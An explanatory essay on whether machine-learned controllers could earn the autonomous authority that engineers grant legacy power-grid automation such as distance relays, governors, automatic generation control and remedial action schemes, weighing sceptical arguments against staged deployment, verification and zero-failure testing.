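# Whether learned models can meet the criteria that earned legacy grid automation its authority

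## What grid automation does and who lets it act

An electric power grid is the network of generators, power lines, transformers and switches that delivers electricity to customers. The high-voltage part, the transmission grid, carries bulk power between regions, and lower-voltage distribution networks carry it the rest of the way. Automatic devices control much of this equipment. They open circuit breakers, shut down power stations and black out whole districts to save the rest of the grid, all without human approval. Engineers have given that authority to legacy automation, which follows rules or formulas people wrote. On the transmission grid, they have mostly withheld it from learned models, whose behaviour comes from fitting data or from trial and error in simulation. People disagree about whether learned models could meet the conditions on which legacy automation got its authority,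 and the answer depends on details of what the older controls do and how fast they do it.

### Frequency, voltage and line limits

A grid's wires store practically no energy, so at every moment generators have to produce what customers are using plus what the lines lose as heat. The grid's frequency shows whether production matches that need. Generators across a whole region turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers draw more than the generators supply, the machines slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds up the machines and raises the frequency.

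The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's reliability standards. Its *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) compares the grid to a water tank that pumps fill and customers drain. The water level represents frequency and has to stay within very tight limits. When supply suddenly drops, spinning generators release energy stored in their rotating mass into the grid. This effect, called inertia, slows the fall in frequency for a few seconds. If nothing else then makes up the shortage, power plants start disconnecting to avoid damage, which NERC (2019) warned in a regulatory petition could lead to widespread blackouts.

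Voltage is roughly the electrical pressure that pushes current through the network. Frequency is the same across an interconnected region, but voltage varies from place to place, so nearby equipment has to hold it steady. Low voltage can stall motors and lead to collapse. High voltage damages insulation, and generators disconnect to avoid damage. On 28 April 2025, high voltage blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. The expert panel's final report, published by the association of European transmission operators (ENTSO-E, 2026), describes fast voltage increases and a cascade of generator disconnections. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls it the first blackout in Continental Europe to involve that combination. Spain lost its entire load of 25,638 megawatts (MW). The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

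Power lines have limits too. Current heats a line and makes it sag, but operators may have several minutes to relieve the overload. If a long line is carrying too much power, a single fault can throw the generators at its two ends out of step, and there is usually less than a second to respond.

The N-1 rule requires frequency, voltage and line flows to stay within acceptable limits after the loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Operators therefore run many lines below what they could carry, to leave room for the extra flow a failure could cause. Some researchers would replace the rule with a calculation of probabilities.

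### The control room

North America has about 100 balancing areas, each with operators who match supply to demand, while reliability coordinators oversee wider regions. Measurements arrive by telemetry every two to six seconds. Software called an energy management system turns them into a view of the grid's current state and sends instructions back. Operators use it to tell generators to raise or lower output, keep reserves ready and prepare for the next failure.

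Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed Nordic grid operators for *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*. The operators reported more active balancing work as generation became more volatile, and they regarded automation as essential. They also worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills it would demand, partly because of earlier experience with outdated systems and too many tools. Only 15 operators answered, so the survey is weak evidence of how common these views are.

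### The automatic controls, from milliseconds to minutes

The protective relay is the fastest of these automatic systems. It measures current and voltage at its own location, detects a fault such as a short circuit, and signals a circuit breaker to open. Most modern relays detect a fault in about 5 milliseconds and the newest in about 2, according to Dagle and Schoenwald (2021) in *Electricity Transmission System Research and Development*, a review for the US Department of Energy. The breaker then takes a few cycles of the current, roughly 17 milliseconds each, to clear the fault.

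Generators have their own controls. A voltage regulator adjusts the current in the generator's field winding to hold the voltage at its terminals. A governor adds mechanical power when frequency drops, in proportion to the size of the drop. Engineers call this proportional response droop. With a typical droop of 5 per cent on a 60 Hz grid, a 3 Hz drop would make the governor add power equal to the generator's full output, so a 0.3 Hz drop makes it add about a tenth of that. Because every governor follows the same kind of rule, hundreds of generators share the work without communicating.

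Remedial action schemes (RAS) cover wider areas. Each scheme takes preset actions when it detects a condition that engineers defined in advance, such as the loss of a particular line under heavy load. The best-known example protects the Pacific AC Intertie, a set of 500-kilovolt lines between the Pacific Northwest and California. If one of the lines trips while too much power is flowing south, the scheme cuts output at hydroelectric plants in the north and disconnects water pumps on the California aqueduct. The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the north-western grid, can also switch on a resistor that burns off 1,400 MW, typically for half a second and never for more than three. The *Remedial Action Scheme Design Guide* (2022) from WECC, the reliability body for western North America, allows such schemes between a few cycles and just under a second to act when stability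 is at stake, and up to several minutes when a line is overheating.

Underfrequency load shedding is the backup when other controls fail to hold frequency steady. When frequency falls past set thresholds, relays disconnect blocks of customers in stages until demand fits the remaining supply. In North America the first stage operates before frequency reaches 59 Hz, early enough to keep power plants from tripping off and deepening the shortage.

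Automatic generation control (AGC) works from the control centre on a scale of seconds to minutes. Governors only stop a fall in frequency; AGC brings it back to 60 Hz. At least every six seconds its software computes the area control error (ACE), in megawatts. Leaving out small corrections for meters and clocks, the formula is:

ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

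B is the area's obligation to support frequency, a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. In a NERC example, an area with a B of −50 has agreed to buy 300 MW but is drawing 310 MW, while frequency is 60.01 Hz. The first term is −10 MW, and subtracting the second term, −5 MW, leaves an error of −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more even though frequency is slightly high, and AGC would normally signal its generators to increase output.

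Dispatch software is slower still. Every few minutes (usually five in US markets), it solves for the cheapest set of generator outputs that meets demand without exceeding line limits.

### Why some controls act alone

Fault current destroys equipment if it persists, and nobody can read an alarm in 5 milliseconds, let alone approve a response. Even control-centre software is too slow for some problems. WECC estimates that a signal takes at least 4 seconds to travel from a substation to the energy management system and back as a command, and it rules out such systems for problems that must be fixed in less than 6 to 10 seconds.

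*Six months after the Iberian blackout*, in Modern Power Systems, reports that the peninsula lost synchronism with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19 and that all its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected two seconds later. Automatic load shedding acted quickly enough in both Spain and Portugal, but it could not stop the collapse because it is designed for a shortage of generation, and the problem was overvoltage. Disconnecting customers does not lower a voltage that is already too high, and it can push the voltage higher because lightly loaded lines tend to raise it.

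Speed also explains why most fast controls are local. Long-distance communication adds delay and can fail, so engineers built relays and governors to work from measurements at their own site. Dagle and Schoenwald note that if every communication link went down, power plants would hold their last instructions and governors would continue to share the work of adjusting output, though the risk would grow with time. Wide-area control in today's grid is generally slow and involves people. RAS are an exception. They act quickly over wide areas by using dedicated communication links and actions that engineers chose beforehand.

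Tedium and cost also explain some of this authority. An operator could approve a dispatch instruction that goes out every five minutes. AGC gets new data about every four seconds, so it can recompute its error about 900 times an hour, and that work is left to a machine as much because it is tedious as because it is fast. RAS let owners send more power over existing lines, and WECC says they have spread mainly because they usually cost less and take less time than new lines or power plants.

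### Degrees of authority

A controller can hold more or less authority, and the steps form a ladder:

1. Unseen trial: the controller runs on live data, and engineers compare its outputs with what the operators did.
2. Advice: the software recommends an action and an operator decides. Software at this level is an advisory tool.
3. Action after approval: the software prepares an action and executes it once an operator agrees.
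4. Action with a veto: the software acts unless an operator stops it.
5. Action alone.

Staged deployment means climbing this ladder one step at a time, with evidence from each step justifying the next. A system at the top acts alone, but it may not operate in a closed loop, where a controller changes the grid and then responds to the result. Many RAS act alone in open loop, taking a preset action without adjusting for what follows.

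Machine learning in transmission control rooms mostly advises operators rather than acting on its own. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes decision-support systems that give operators insights and recommendations in real time. Interest in going beyond advice is growing. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, held a summit in October 2026 on applying AI to its work. Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, reports that board member Le Xie urged the industry towards "responsible optimism".

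Not all legacy automation has full authority to act, and one scheme can have different levels of authority for different decisions. Most remedial action schemes (RAS) must be armed, or switched to readiness, when power flows reach a level at which a failure would be dangerous. Some owners arm them automatically. Others leave arming to the dispatcher, in which case the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC) wants written procedures or software to recommend when to do it. Where there is a choice of which customers to cut off, the scheme makes an initial selection that the dispatcher can override. Once armed, the scheme acts without human approval. Its designers split the authority this way so that a person can keep the slower decision about readiness without delaying the scheme's response to a failure.

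In the western interconnection, a reliability coordinator must approve a remedial action scheme (RAS) before its owner may depend on it. The owner has to show that the grid would still meet its performance requirements if any single component of the scheme failed. NERC's standard then requires a functional test at least every six years, or every twelve for schemes that could do little harm, and a new evaluation at least every five years. If the owner changes the scheme's logic for any reason other than to correct an error, the owner must resubmit the scheme for review, which would be a heavy burden for owners who expect to retrain a controller.

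### Learned models and the four criteria

An engineer who designs a governor writes down the relation between frequency and power and chooses the constants. A learned model also uses a formula to turn inputs into outputs, but a training procedure sets the formula's great many adjustable numbers. The usual kind is the neural network, which passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as a cut-off, to the sums. To train a network to forecast demand, for example, a program repeatedly feeds it past weather and demand data, measures the error in its forecasts and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error.

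Reinforcement learning (RL) suits problems where nobody has a list of right answers. The controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score, called a reward. It might gain points for every second that voltages stay within limits and lose points for each customer it disconnects. Training adjusts the weights so that actions leading to higher scores become more likely. No engineer writes the resulting rule, and it may be hard to work out from the weights.

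One argument holds that good outputs alone don't justify letting a system act on the grid, and it appeals to four criteria that legacy automation is said to have met. Such automation is deterministic, so the same measurements always produce the same action. It is physics-derived, with formulas and settings that follow from known laws of circuits and machines. It is narrow, since each device does one job and has a few possible actions. It is exhaustively studied, because engineers worked through the conditions it would face before they switched it on.

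Both this history and its use as a standard can be disputed. Relays and RAS sometimes act when they should not or fail to act when they should. Dagle and Schoenwald list the need to plan for "an exhaustive set of potential scenarios" among the difficulties of traditional RAS, and WECC concedes that testing every feature of a large scheme under all operating conditions can be impractical. Relays may also have gained their authority partly because no human could have done their job. Even if the four criteria describe how engineers came to trust the old controls, other properties might justify trust in new ones.

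The first position in the dispute is that learned models lack the four properties, so they should not act on the transmission grid without a person's approval. The second is that they can gain equivalent properties through a limited scope, mathematical proof of what they can output, and staged deployment. The third is that learned models should choose the settings of conventional controls and leave the fast action to those controls.

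## The case that learned models lack what earned the trust

The sceptical position does not depend on learned models performing badly. Sceptics can grant that a network gets nearly every test case right and still hold that test scores are weaker evidence than engineers had for legacy automation, too weak to let a model act alone on the transmission grid. Assembled from the published objections, the argument runs:

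1. A controller should act without approval only if engineers can predict what it will do in the conditions it may meet, and can find and correct the cause when it goes wrong.
2. Legacy automation met that requirement because it was deterministic, physics-derived, narrow and exhaustively studied.
3. A learned model takes its rule from data, so no known law connects the cases engineers have tested with the cases they have not.
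4. More testing cannot close that gap, because real faults are rare, simulated faults are imperfect and the possible inputs are far too many to try.
5. On the transmission grid, a wrong action can grow into a blackout before anyone is able to reverse it.
6. Nothing else yet provides the assurance that the missing properties gave.
7. Learned models should therefore stay advisory, and a person or a conventional control should take the action.

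Step 2 is a historical claim, and the record of relays and other automatic controls casts some doubt on it. Step 6 is easy to overlook, but the conclusion depends on it. Mathematical proofs about what a network can output, for example, might provide the missing assurance.

### A distance relay worked by hand

The distance relay, a common protective relay on transmission lines, shows what sceptics have in mind. It divides the voltage at its end of the line by the current flowing into the line:

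Z = V / I

Z is the impedance, the opposition to alternating current, in ohms. At a solid short circuit the voltage falls almost to zero, so the voltage at the relay is the voltage drop along the wire between the relay and the fault. Dividing this voltage by the current gives the impedance of that stretch of wire, which is proportional to its length, so the relay in effect measures the distance to the fault.

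On a line with an impedance of 10 ohms, the engineer sets the relay's first zone at 80 per cent of the line, or 8 ohms, and the relay trips at once for any fault that reads less than that. A fault 60 per cent of the way along might produce 24,000 volts and 4,000 amps at the relay, which gives 6 ohms, so the relay trips. A fault at 95 per cent reads 9.5 ohms and falls in a second zone, which reaches past the end of the line and typically trips after a few tenths of a second. The engineer stops the first zone short because instruments have errors. If it covered all 10 ohms, a fault just beyond the far end could read 9.9, and the relay would disconnect a healthy line.

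On real lines, however, several conditions can distort the reading. The Power System Relaying and Control Committee of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body, lists several in *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), including resistance in the fault itself, coupling between parallel lines and extra current from a third terminal.

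To illustrate the last of these, suppose a second source joins the 10-ohm line at its midpoint and a fault occurs 7 ohms from the relay. The relay's end supplies 2,000 amps and the second source adds 2,000 more, so the final 2 ohms before the fault carry 4,000 amps. The voltage at the relay is 2,000 × 5 + 4,000 × 2, or 18,000 volts. The relay divides this voltage by its own 2,000 amps, gets 9 ohms instead of 7, and delays a trip it should have made immediately.

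So the relay can be wrong, but the engineer can calculate the error in advance with the same circuit law and trace it to one number, the 8-ohm reach. Raising the reach to 9.5 ohms would fix this case but would leave only a 5 per cent margin whenever the second source is out of service. Finding settings that work in every such scenario takes a great deal of time, according to PSRC, which calls the design of some schemes "a combination of science and art" and notes that different engineers may reach different solutions. The term "physics-derived" therefore fits the relay's formula but slightly overstates how far physics determines its settings.

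### The same job done by a network

Suppose a neural network takes over. Its inputs might be one cycle of measurements, with 16 samples for each of three voltages and three currents, or 96 numbers in all. Many thousands of weights turn these into a single output, trip or hold. Now suppose the network holds when it should trip for a fault 70 per cent of the way along the line.

No single weight in a neural network corresponds to a relay's reach. Most weights contribute something to every output, so when the network misses a fault, nobody can identify the part responsible. The usual repair is to add the missed fault to the training data and retrain, but this shifts weights throughout the network and may change its response to faults it used to handle correctly. Engineers have to repeat the whole test programme to find out which responses changed, whereas they know in advance which faults a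 change to a relay's reach will affect.

The network also gives no warning by itself when inputs are unlike its training data. It multiplies and adds whatever numbers arrive. Designers can add a separate check. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study of AI in transmission and distribution, recommends flagging data outside the range used in training. Such a check would catch a voltage higher than any in the training set, but it could miss an unusual combination of ordinary values.

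PSRC observes that faults in the field often look different from simulated ones. Physics-based relays may handle such faults better, and they fail "predictably", whereas learned methods tend to do poorly on patterns absent from their training. The committee also concedes that physics-based methods perform worse when engineers' models of the grid are inaccurate, as they often are.

### Too few faults to learn from

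Faults are rare, so there are few real examples for training a model. PSRC reports that China's State Grid had around 2,000 faults in a year on about 620,000 kilometres of lines above 220 kilovolts. At that rate, a line 310 kilometres long would have one fault a year on average. Records from that line alone could never cover the possible fault types, locations and resistances. Records from other lines enlarge the set but may not match the line in question. Simulation can supply as many faults as needed, but someone has to show that they resemble real ones. Stewart and colleagues put the combined inaccuracy of simulated training data at around 10 per cent. On the 10-ohm line, an error of that size would use up half the margin the engineer left at the far end.

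The grid also keeps changing. PSRC warns that a neural network trained for one line might need retraining whenever the surrounding connections change, and retraining could take the relay out of service and leave the line unprotected.

Conventional relays have an established route to acceptance, in which manufacturers test each type against common requirements such as the international standard IEC 60255 and outside bodies check the results. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026) finds no widely adopted equivalent for learned systems. Published studies differ simultaneously in the grids they simulate, the measurements they assume and how they validate results, so a reader can seldom tell which of two methods is better.

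*EvEMTBench* (2026), an open benchmark for learned protection, reports reference results that vary with the protection task, the available measurements and the test of generalisation, and they do not support any single ranking of models. A single score would also combine mistakes with very different consequences, such as missing a fault and disconnecting a healthy line. The benchmark computes its false-alarm rate for fault detection from quiet moments within fault recordings and leaves out harmless events such as routine switching, so a model could score well and still trip whenever a line is switched. The results support keeping established protection methods alongside learned ones for comparison, but they do not show that the established methods are generally better.

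PSRC argues that a learned relay scheme with a 99.9 per cent success rate, deployed across a major grid, would still produce dozens of failures a day. At one failure in a thousand, that implies tens of thousands of decisions a day, while the Chinese lines had five or six faults a day. The estimate makes sense only if it also counts the occasions when a relay must not trip, for example during a fault on a neighbouring line. PSRC gives no count of those, so "dozens" is a rough illustration. It is still useful, because most of a relay's decisions should be not to trip, and a false-alarm rate that looks tiny in a paper might be intolerable in service.

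Duplicating equipment, the standard defence against failure, helps less with learned models. PSRC points out that redundancy does not make software more reliable if both copies are identical. If the same trained network ran in 500 substations, any flaw in it would be present in all of them. Conventional digital relays also run software and so have this problem too, but their engineers can at least check the software against a formula.

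### Who answers for the action

NERC said in a November 2024 white paper that the operator should have the final input on actions generated by AI. The white paper is not binding, unlike NERC's reliability standards.

Researchers at RTE, the French transmission operator, rejected a fully autonomous grid in 2020. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues argued that coordination, responsibility, accountability and explainability "can only be reasonably achieved by humans today". They proposed an assistant that filters information and recommends actions while the operator remains responsible for the result. This objection would hold even if models became much more accurate, because after a blackout somebody has to explain to regulators and the public why a line opened, and pointing to the model's weights would not explain it.

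Marot and colleagues also warned that, under their own proposal, operators who receive persuasive recommendations all day may come to rely on them and lose the expertise needed to reject a bad one. The tool would then have authority in practice, even though it is formally advisory. Sceptics who want learned models to stay advisory therefore have to explain how operators will keep their skills. Marot and colleagues suggested regular training and some manual problem-solving.

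Utilities seem poorly prepared to account for what these systems do. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, cites an expert who believes few utilities could work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what action it had taken and why. This is one person's impression, not a survey result. Part of the problem is ordinary record-keeping, since a utility can log a model's inputs and outputs, but it is harder to establish why the model acted as it did. Regulators have begun to take an interest. Utility Dive reported in September 2026 that New York had audited its utilities' use of AI and saw risk in a "growing dependency" on it.

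Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory ranked grid applications from green to red by the harm that could follow if each one failed or an attacker tampered with it. Their criteria included the size and length of an outage, danger to life, damage to equipment and cost. They rated predictive maintenance green, fault location orange and autonomous grid control red. In autonomous grid control, AI changes protection settings and responds to disturbances by itself. In one of their examples, corrupted frequency data leads the system to split the grid when nothing is wrong.

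Their advice follows the ranking. A utility can fully automate outage texts to customers, but an AI that controls a transmission breaker "should be under human supervision". Autonomous protection may need a hybrid design with a conventional or manual fallback.

A conventional relay that operates the same breaker would also rank red, because the ranking measures how bad a failure would be, not how likely it is. The case against learned models in particular therefore depends on other risks that Stewart and colleagues list: there is no standard way to test AI under all grid scenarios, models become outdated as the grid changes, and operators may be unable to interpret the output.

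Whether a person can supervise an AI also depends on how quickly it must act. An operator can review an AI's proposed switching plan for the afternoon, but fast protection leaves no time for review. Limiting AI to an advisory role therefore excludes it from fast protection, which stays with legacy automation.

Stewart and colleagues do not fully accept the sceptical conclusion. They warn that refusing AI also carries risks, and they would allow closed-loop control of specific functions after a trial in which, for example, 99 per cent of the AI's recommendations proved correct. The remaining 1 per cent is ten times the error rate at which PSRC foresees dozens of failures a day. The two figures are compatible if the 99 per cent threshold applies to slow functions that leave time for correction, but they show how little agreement there is on how accurate the AI must be.

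### Determinism and predictability

Of the four criteria, determinism gives the least support to the case against learned models. A trained network with fixed weights performs the same arithmetic every time, so the same measurements give the same output. Some models choose their outputs partly at random, but engineers can switch that off. The only exception is a model that keeps learning in service, because its weights may change between one fault and the next.

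Sceptics want predictability, meaning that an engineer can state the output before running the model. They accept abrupt changes in output when the threshold is known, as it is for the distance relay, which trips at 7.99 ohms and holds at 8.01. The network's boundary between tripping and holding is a surface in 96 dimensions, which nobody can draw. Even if each input could take only ten values, there would be 10^96 combinations to test.

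Engineers never tried every combination for the relay either. Circuit law reduces the relay's measurements to an impedance, which has two parts and can be plotted on a paper chart. Impedance also rises steadily with distance, so if the relay responds correctly to faults at 60 and 70 per cent of the line, it will respond correctly at 65 under the same conditions. In practice, a few thousand tests can therefore stand for all the rest. Calling the relay "exhaustively studied" relies on the physics as well as the tests, and this reliance is the hardest part of the sceptical case to answer.

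Learned models can also be narrow, which limits both the damage they can do and the number of cases to study. PSRC describes a neural network already used in a commercial product and illustrates it with only nine neurons. After a relay disconnects one of a line's three conductors, the other two can keep a small arc burning at the fault, and reconnecting before it goes out fails. The network estimates from the voltage waveform whether the arc has gone out. Its output is one of several weighted criteria, so an error by the network alone does not necessarily cause a wrong decision.

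PSRC points out that an ordinary relay, like a learned classifier, computes a feature from its measurements and compares it with a threshold. The committee asks why a network that uses the same features as the relay would do better, and why one that uses abstract features with no visible connection to the physics would work better at all. Attempts to answer the second question are at an early stage. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) describes two approaches, explaining a model's outputs after the fact and building physical constraints into its structure, and finds both largely unexplored in the protection literature.

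PSRC allows an exception for faults that have no clear physical model, such as a broken line that lies on dry ground and draws very little current. Engineers using conventional methods cannot meet the physics criterion for these faults either, and the committee expects learned models to help if the data exist.

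## The case that learned models can take the same route

PSRC's arc-detecting network already contributes to real reclosing decisions, and engineers gave it that role without first settling whether neural networks in general deserve trust. Utilities granted authority to automatic controls one function at a time: a distance relay, a governor, a scheme for one set of line failures. The optimistic case is that other learned models could earn authority the same way, each with evidence about its own task only.

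Digital relays are a precedent for accepting an unfamiliar technology by running it next to a familiar one. In February 1971 the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric connected Prodar 70, the first computer-based relay for a transmission line, to a 230-kilovolt line and kept the older electromechanical relays running alongside it. Udren (2013) describes service until 1977 with no failures to operate and no false trips. The precedent is imperfect because engineers had written the rule that the computer followed.

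### An equivalent for each criterion

To meet the determinism criterion, engineers freeze a model's weights before testing and treat a retrained network as a new version. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) recommends monitoring model versions and input data, and notes that NERC's cybersecurity rules on logging and change control are relevant to AI security functions that influence grid operations.

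To meet the criterion of derivation from physics, designers put known laws and limits around the network. Donti's *Explainability, interpretability, & safety in ML for electric power systems* describes a controller whose last step moves whatever the network proposes to the nearest action that provably keeps the system stable. This guarantee depends on the engineers' model of the system but not on training, so it holds even for a network with random weights. The extra step takes computing time.

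Limiting a learned model to a narrow task may do the most to help it meet these criteria. Suppose a network controls only one transformer's tap, which adjusts voltage in small steps, and can move it up one step, down one step or not at all. Engineers can simulate all three actions in every condition they plan for. If all three are acceptable, any choice the network makes is acceptable, so engineers don't have to test it on every combination of inputs, which would be impossible. Designers would still have to limit the number of consecutive steps in one direction. This approach fails for a protective relay because, although it has only two actions, either can be disastrous at the wrong moment.

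The optimist proposes to meet the criterion of exhaustive study by combining verification with trials. A proof covers the inputs between test points, as circuit law does for the distance relay, and trials on live data show whether the proof's assumptions match the real grid.

*Assured autonomy* (2025) argues that grids suit this approach unusually well because operators already plan for bad days rather than average ones and have telemetry, alarms and protection to fall back on. It proposes adding stress tests that search for catastrophic conditions, and explicit rules for handing control back. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, is more restrictive. It excludes agents from protection and the first response to frequency changes, where their variable behaviour is a liability, and limits them to decisions that take minutes to days. Their authority over those decisions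 depends on how much information the decision needs, how reversible an error is and how long a person has to react.

### The "Closing the Loop" framework

Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022), in *Closing the Loop*, worked out how to produce some of the evidence this argument needs. Their loops run inside the training process, where a model's weak points guide the choice of new training data. They are not closed loops on the grid. The framework addresses five challenges for models that learn from physics simulations:

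1. Creating the data. A simulator can run any case but not every case, so engineers have to choose which ones matter.
2. Preparing the data. Dangerous cases may be rare, and the test data must resemble the training data.
3. Training. Too simple a network misses detail, and too flexible a one memorises its examples. A penalty for departing from known physics helps it fill the gaps between examples.
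4. Assessing performance. An average test score guarantees nothing about untested inputs.
5. Embedding the model in a larger optimisation or control problem, and noticing when conditions no longer match the training data.

Stiasny and colleagues applied the framework to a simulation of the proposed North Sea Wind Power Hub, an offshore grid that would collect power from wind farms and send it ashore. The danger they studied was oscillation. Engineers measure how quickly an oscillation dies away by its damping ratio, in per cent:

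ζ = −100σ / √(σ² + ω²)

Here ω is the speed of the swing and σ is its rate of growth, which is negative when the swing is shrinking. With σ = −4.4 and ω = 65.8, the ratio is about 6.7 per cent, well above the study's minimum of 3 per cent. The neural network took two power set points for the turbines and two droop settings, and estimated the lowest damping ratio that would remain after the loss of any one turbine. An exact calculation must solve the hub's power flows and recompute its oscillations for every such loss, which is too slow to repeat inside an optimisation.

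A good average score proves little here. Of 194,481 evenly spaced test points, 81 per cent were comfortably stable and only 1,399, or 0.7 per cent, lay within a quarter of a percentage point of the limit. A network could misjudge all 1,399 and still get more than 99 per cent of the points right. The researchers therefore paused training, ran the half-trained network on a million random inputs, chose 200 that it placed near the limit, simulated them properly and added them to the training data. Near the limit, about 200 points chosen this way helped the network as much as a considerably larger number of ordinary ones.

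They also compared sampling with proof by testing how far an input could move from one corner of the input space before the network's stability classification changed. In one sampling run, the estimate dropped sharply at roughly the 1,100th point. Another run needed several hundred thousand points to get equally close to the true distance, which verification gives exactly.

That proof covers the network's classification, not the hub itself. If the network wrongly labels a region stable, verification will confirm that it gives that label throughout the region. Stiasny and colleagues concede that the exact physical calculation is too slow to yield guarantees over the whole range of inputs. Their network also had only four inputs, compared with 96 for the relay network described earlier.

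In 2022, machine learning was judged not yet proved ready for wide adoption in power systems. Research has since expanded from building models to testing and containing them. For *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), Cremer, Kelly and colleagues surveyed about 110 experts, roughly half of them from system operators and utilities. Forty-eight per cent reported that machine learning was already in use for forecasting, and no more than 9 per cent reported its use for any other application. In the roadmap, a tool moves from proof of principle to deployment through shared test facilities, with "switchbacks" that return a project to an earlier stage if it falls short. Antoine Marot of RTE, who co-wrote the 2020 paper rejecting a fully autonomous grid, also co-wrote the roadmap.

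### Staged deployment, step by step

PSRC's criteria for accepting AI in the field include progressive implementation, tests of the main risk scenarios and redundancy in case of failure. For a slow, bounded function such as adjusting generator output, a programme on those lines might look like this:

| Stage | Test to enter | Test to leave | Conventional fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen trial | Frozen weights, proven output limits, clean results on simulated and recorded events | A set number of clean demands, with missed and needless actions counted separately | The existing control does all the work |
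| Advice | Trained operators and a full log of inputs and outputs | A review of rejected recommendations finds none that was dangerous | Operators follow existing procedures |
| Action after approval | A tested link to the equipment and an automatic check on each action | Approved actions have the effects engineers predicted | Without approval, the existing control continues |
| Action with a veto | Drills show that operators can step in in time | A long run in which no veto was necessary to prevent harm | A veto or failed check restores the existing control |
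| Action alone | Approval from the body responsible for reliability | No exit: drift, retraining or a changed grid sends the model back down | Automatic reversion, with regular tests that it still works |

A trial in which the model doesn't act is less informative than it looks. Fault records later show whether a relay faced a real fault, but nobody can observe the result of a power-flow change that was never made, so engineers have to simulate it. Once the model does act, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) points out that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that braking was necessary.

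Fast protection also has to skip the middle stages, because they depend on a person. The nearest substitute is to pair the network with a conventional relay. If both must signal a trip before the breaker opens, the network cannot cause a false trip alone, but it can block a necessary one. If either can open the breaker, the network can catch faults the relay misses, but it can also disconnect a healthy line.

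The fallbacks themselves need scrutiny. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) describes a learned frequency controller with two checks on each action. The first adds the action's expected effect to the measured line flows, and the second simulates the resulting frequency. If a line would exceed its limit, or frequency would fall far enough to trigger load shedding, conventional AGC takes over. The paper claims this holds the worst case to current industry standards, but that is true only for the dangers the checks cover. The published procedure does not check voltage, the problem that blacked out Spain and Portugal.

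*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a learned controller that hands over to a conventional optimiser when it is too uncertain. At one setting in simulation, the controller handed over 61.5 per cent of the time, which removed 88 per cent of the gap in constraint cost, a measure of broken limits, in critical states. A utility that relied on such a design would have to keep the optimiser in full working order, because it would be used most of the time.

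A model's slow deterioration is harder to catch than a single bad action. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) recall in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* that weekday peak load in PJM's area fell by an average of 10.4 per cent between March and May 2020. Pandemic restrictions had changed how people used electricity, and models trained on earlier data no longer fitted. The PJM staff say it can be difficult to tell when to retrain a model or switch to a backup, and that alarms help only if someone is free to respond. PJM abandoned one successful forecasting model for lack of dedicated staff to maintain it.

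### How many clean demands are enough

An exit test needs a numerical criterion. Engineers can get one from zero-failure testing, which puts an upper bound on a controller's failure rate after a run of correct decisions. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the method as well established. A demand is an occasion on which the controller must decide correctly, and p is the fraction of demands on which it fails. If demands are independent, the chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, since a controller with any higher failure rate would be less likely than that to produce such a run. For small p, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

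Showing that a failure rate is below 4.55 per cent, or 1 in 22, takes about 65 demands without a failure, while showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A remedial action scheme that faces five demands a year would need 13 years to show that it meets the looser target and 6,000 years to show that it meets the stricter one.

The test is also difficult for good controllers to pass. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system whose true failure rate is about half the permitted one. If the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 demands, such a system would average 1.5 failures in 30,000 demands and would have none only about 22 per cent of the time. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the lax target would require just over 100 demands instead of 65.

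Legacy automation did not pass this test either. Prodar 70 served for about six years, and even if its line had suffered ten faults a year, its clean record would have covered only 60 demands. Its engineers must have relied on something besides that record, chiefly a rule they understood. This helps the optimists' case, because it would be unfair to require 6,000 years of service only of learned models. But the optimists still need a substitute for that rule.

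### Adding demands from simulators and archives

Simulated faults could count as evidence alongside real ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Robust Protection in DER-Rich Distribution Grids* (2020) tested a learned relay for distribution lines on thousands of simulated cases, including some under changed conditions. As peak load rose by 10, 20 and then 30 per cent, the learned relay's failure rate rose from 0.62 to 0.83 per cent, while that of conventional overcurrent protection rose from 7.1 to 10.4 per cent.

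Learned relays can also be tested on archived recordings of real faults. If a relay correctly handled recordings of all 2,000 or so faults that China's State Grid had in a year, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.15 per cent. At that pace, the bound would fall to 1 in 10,000 in 15 years instead of 6,000.

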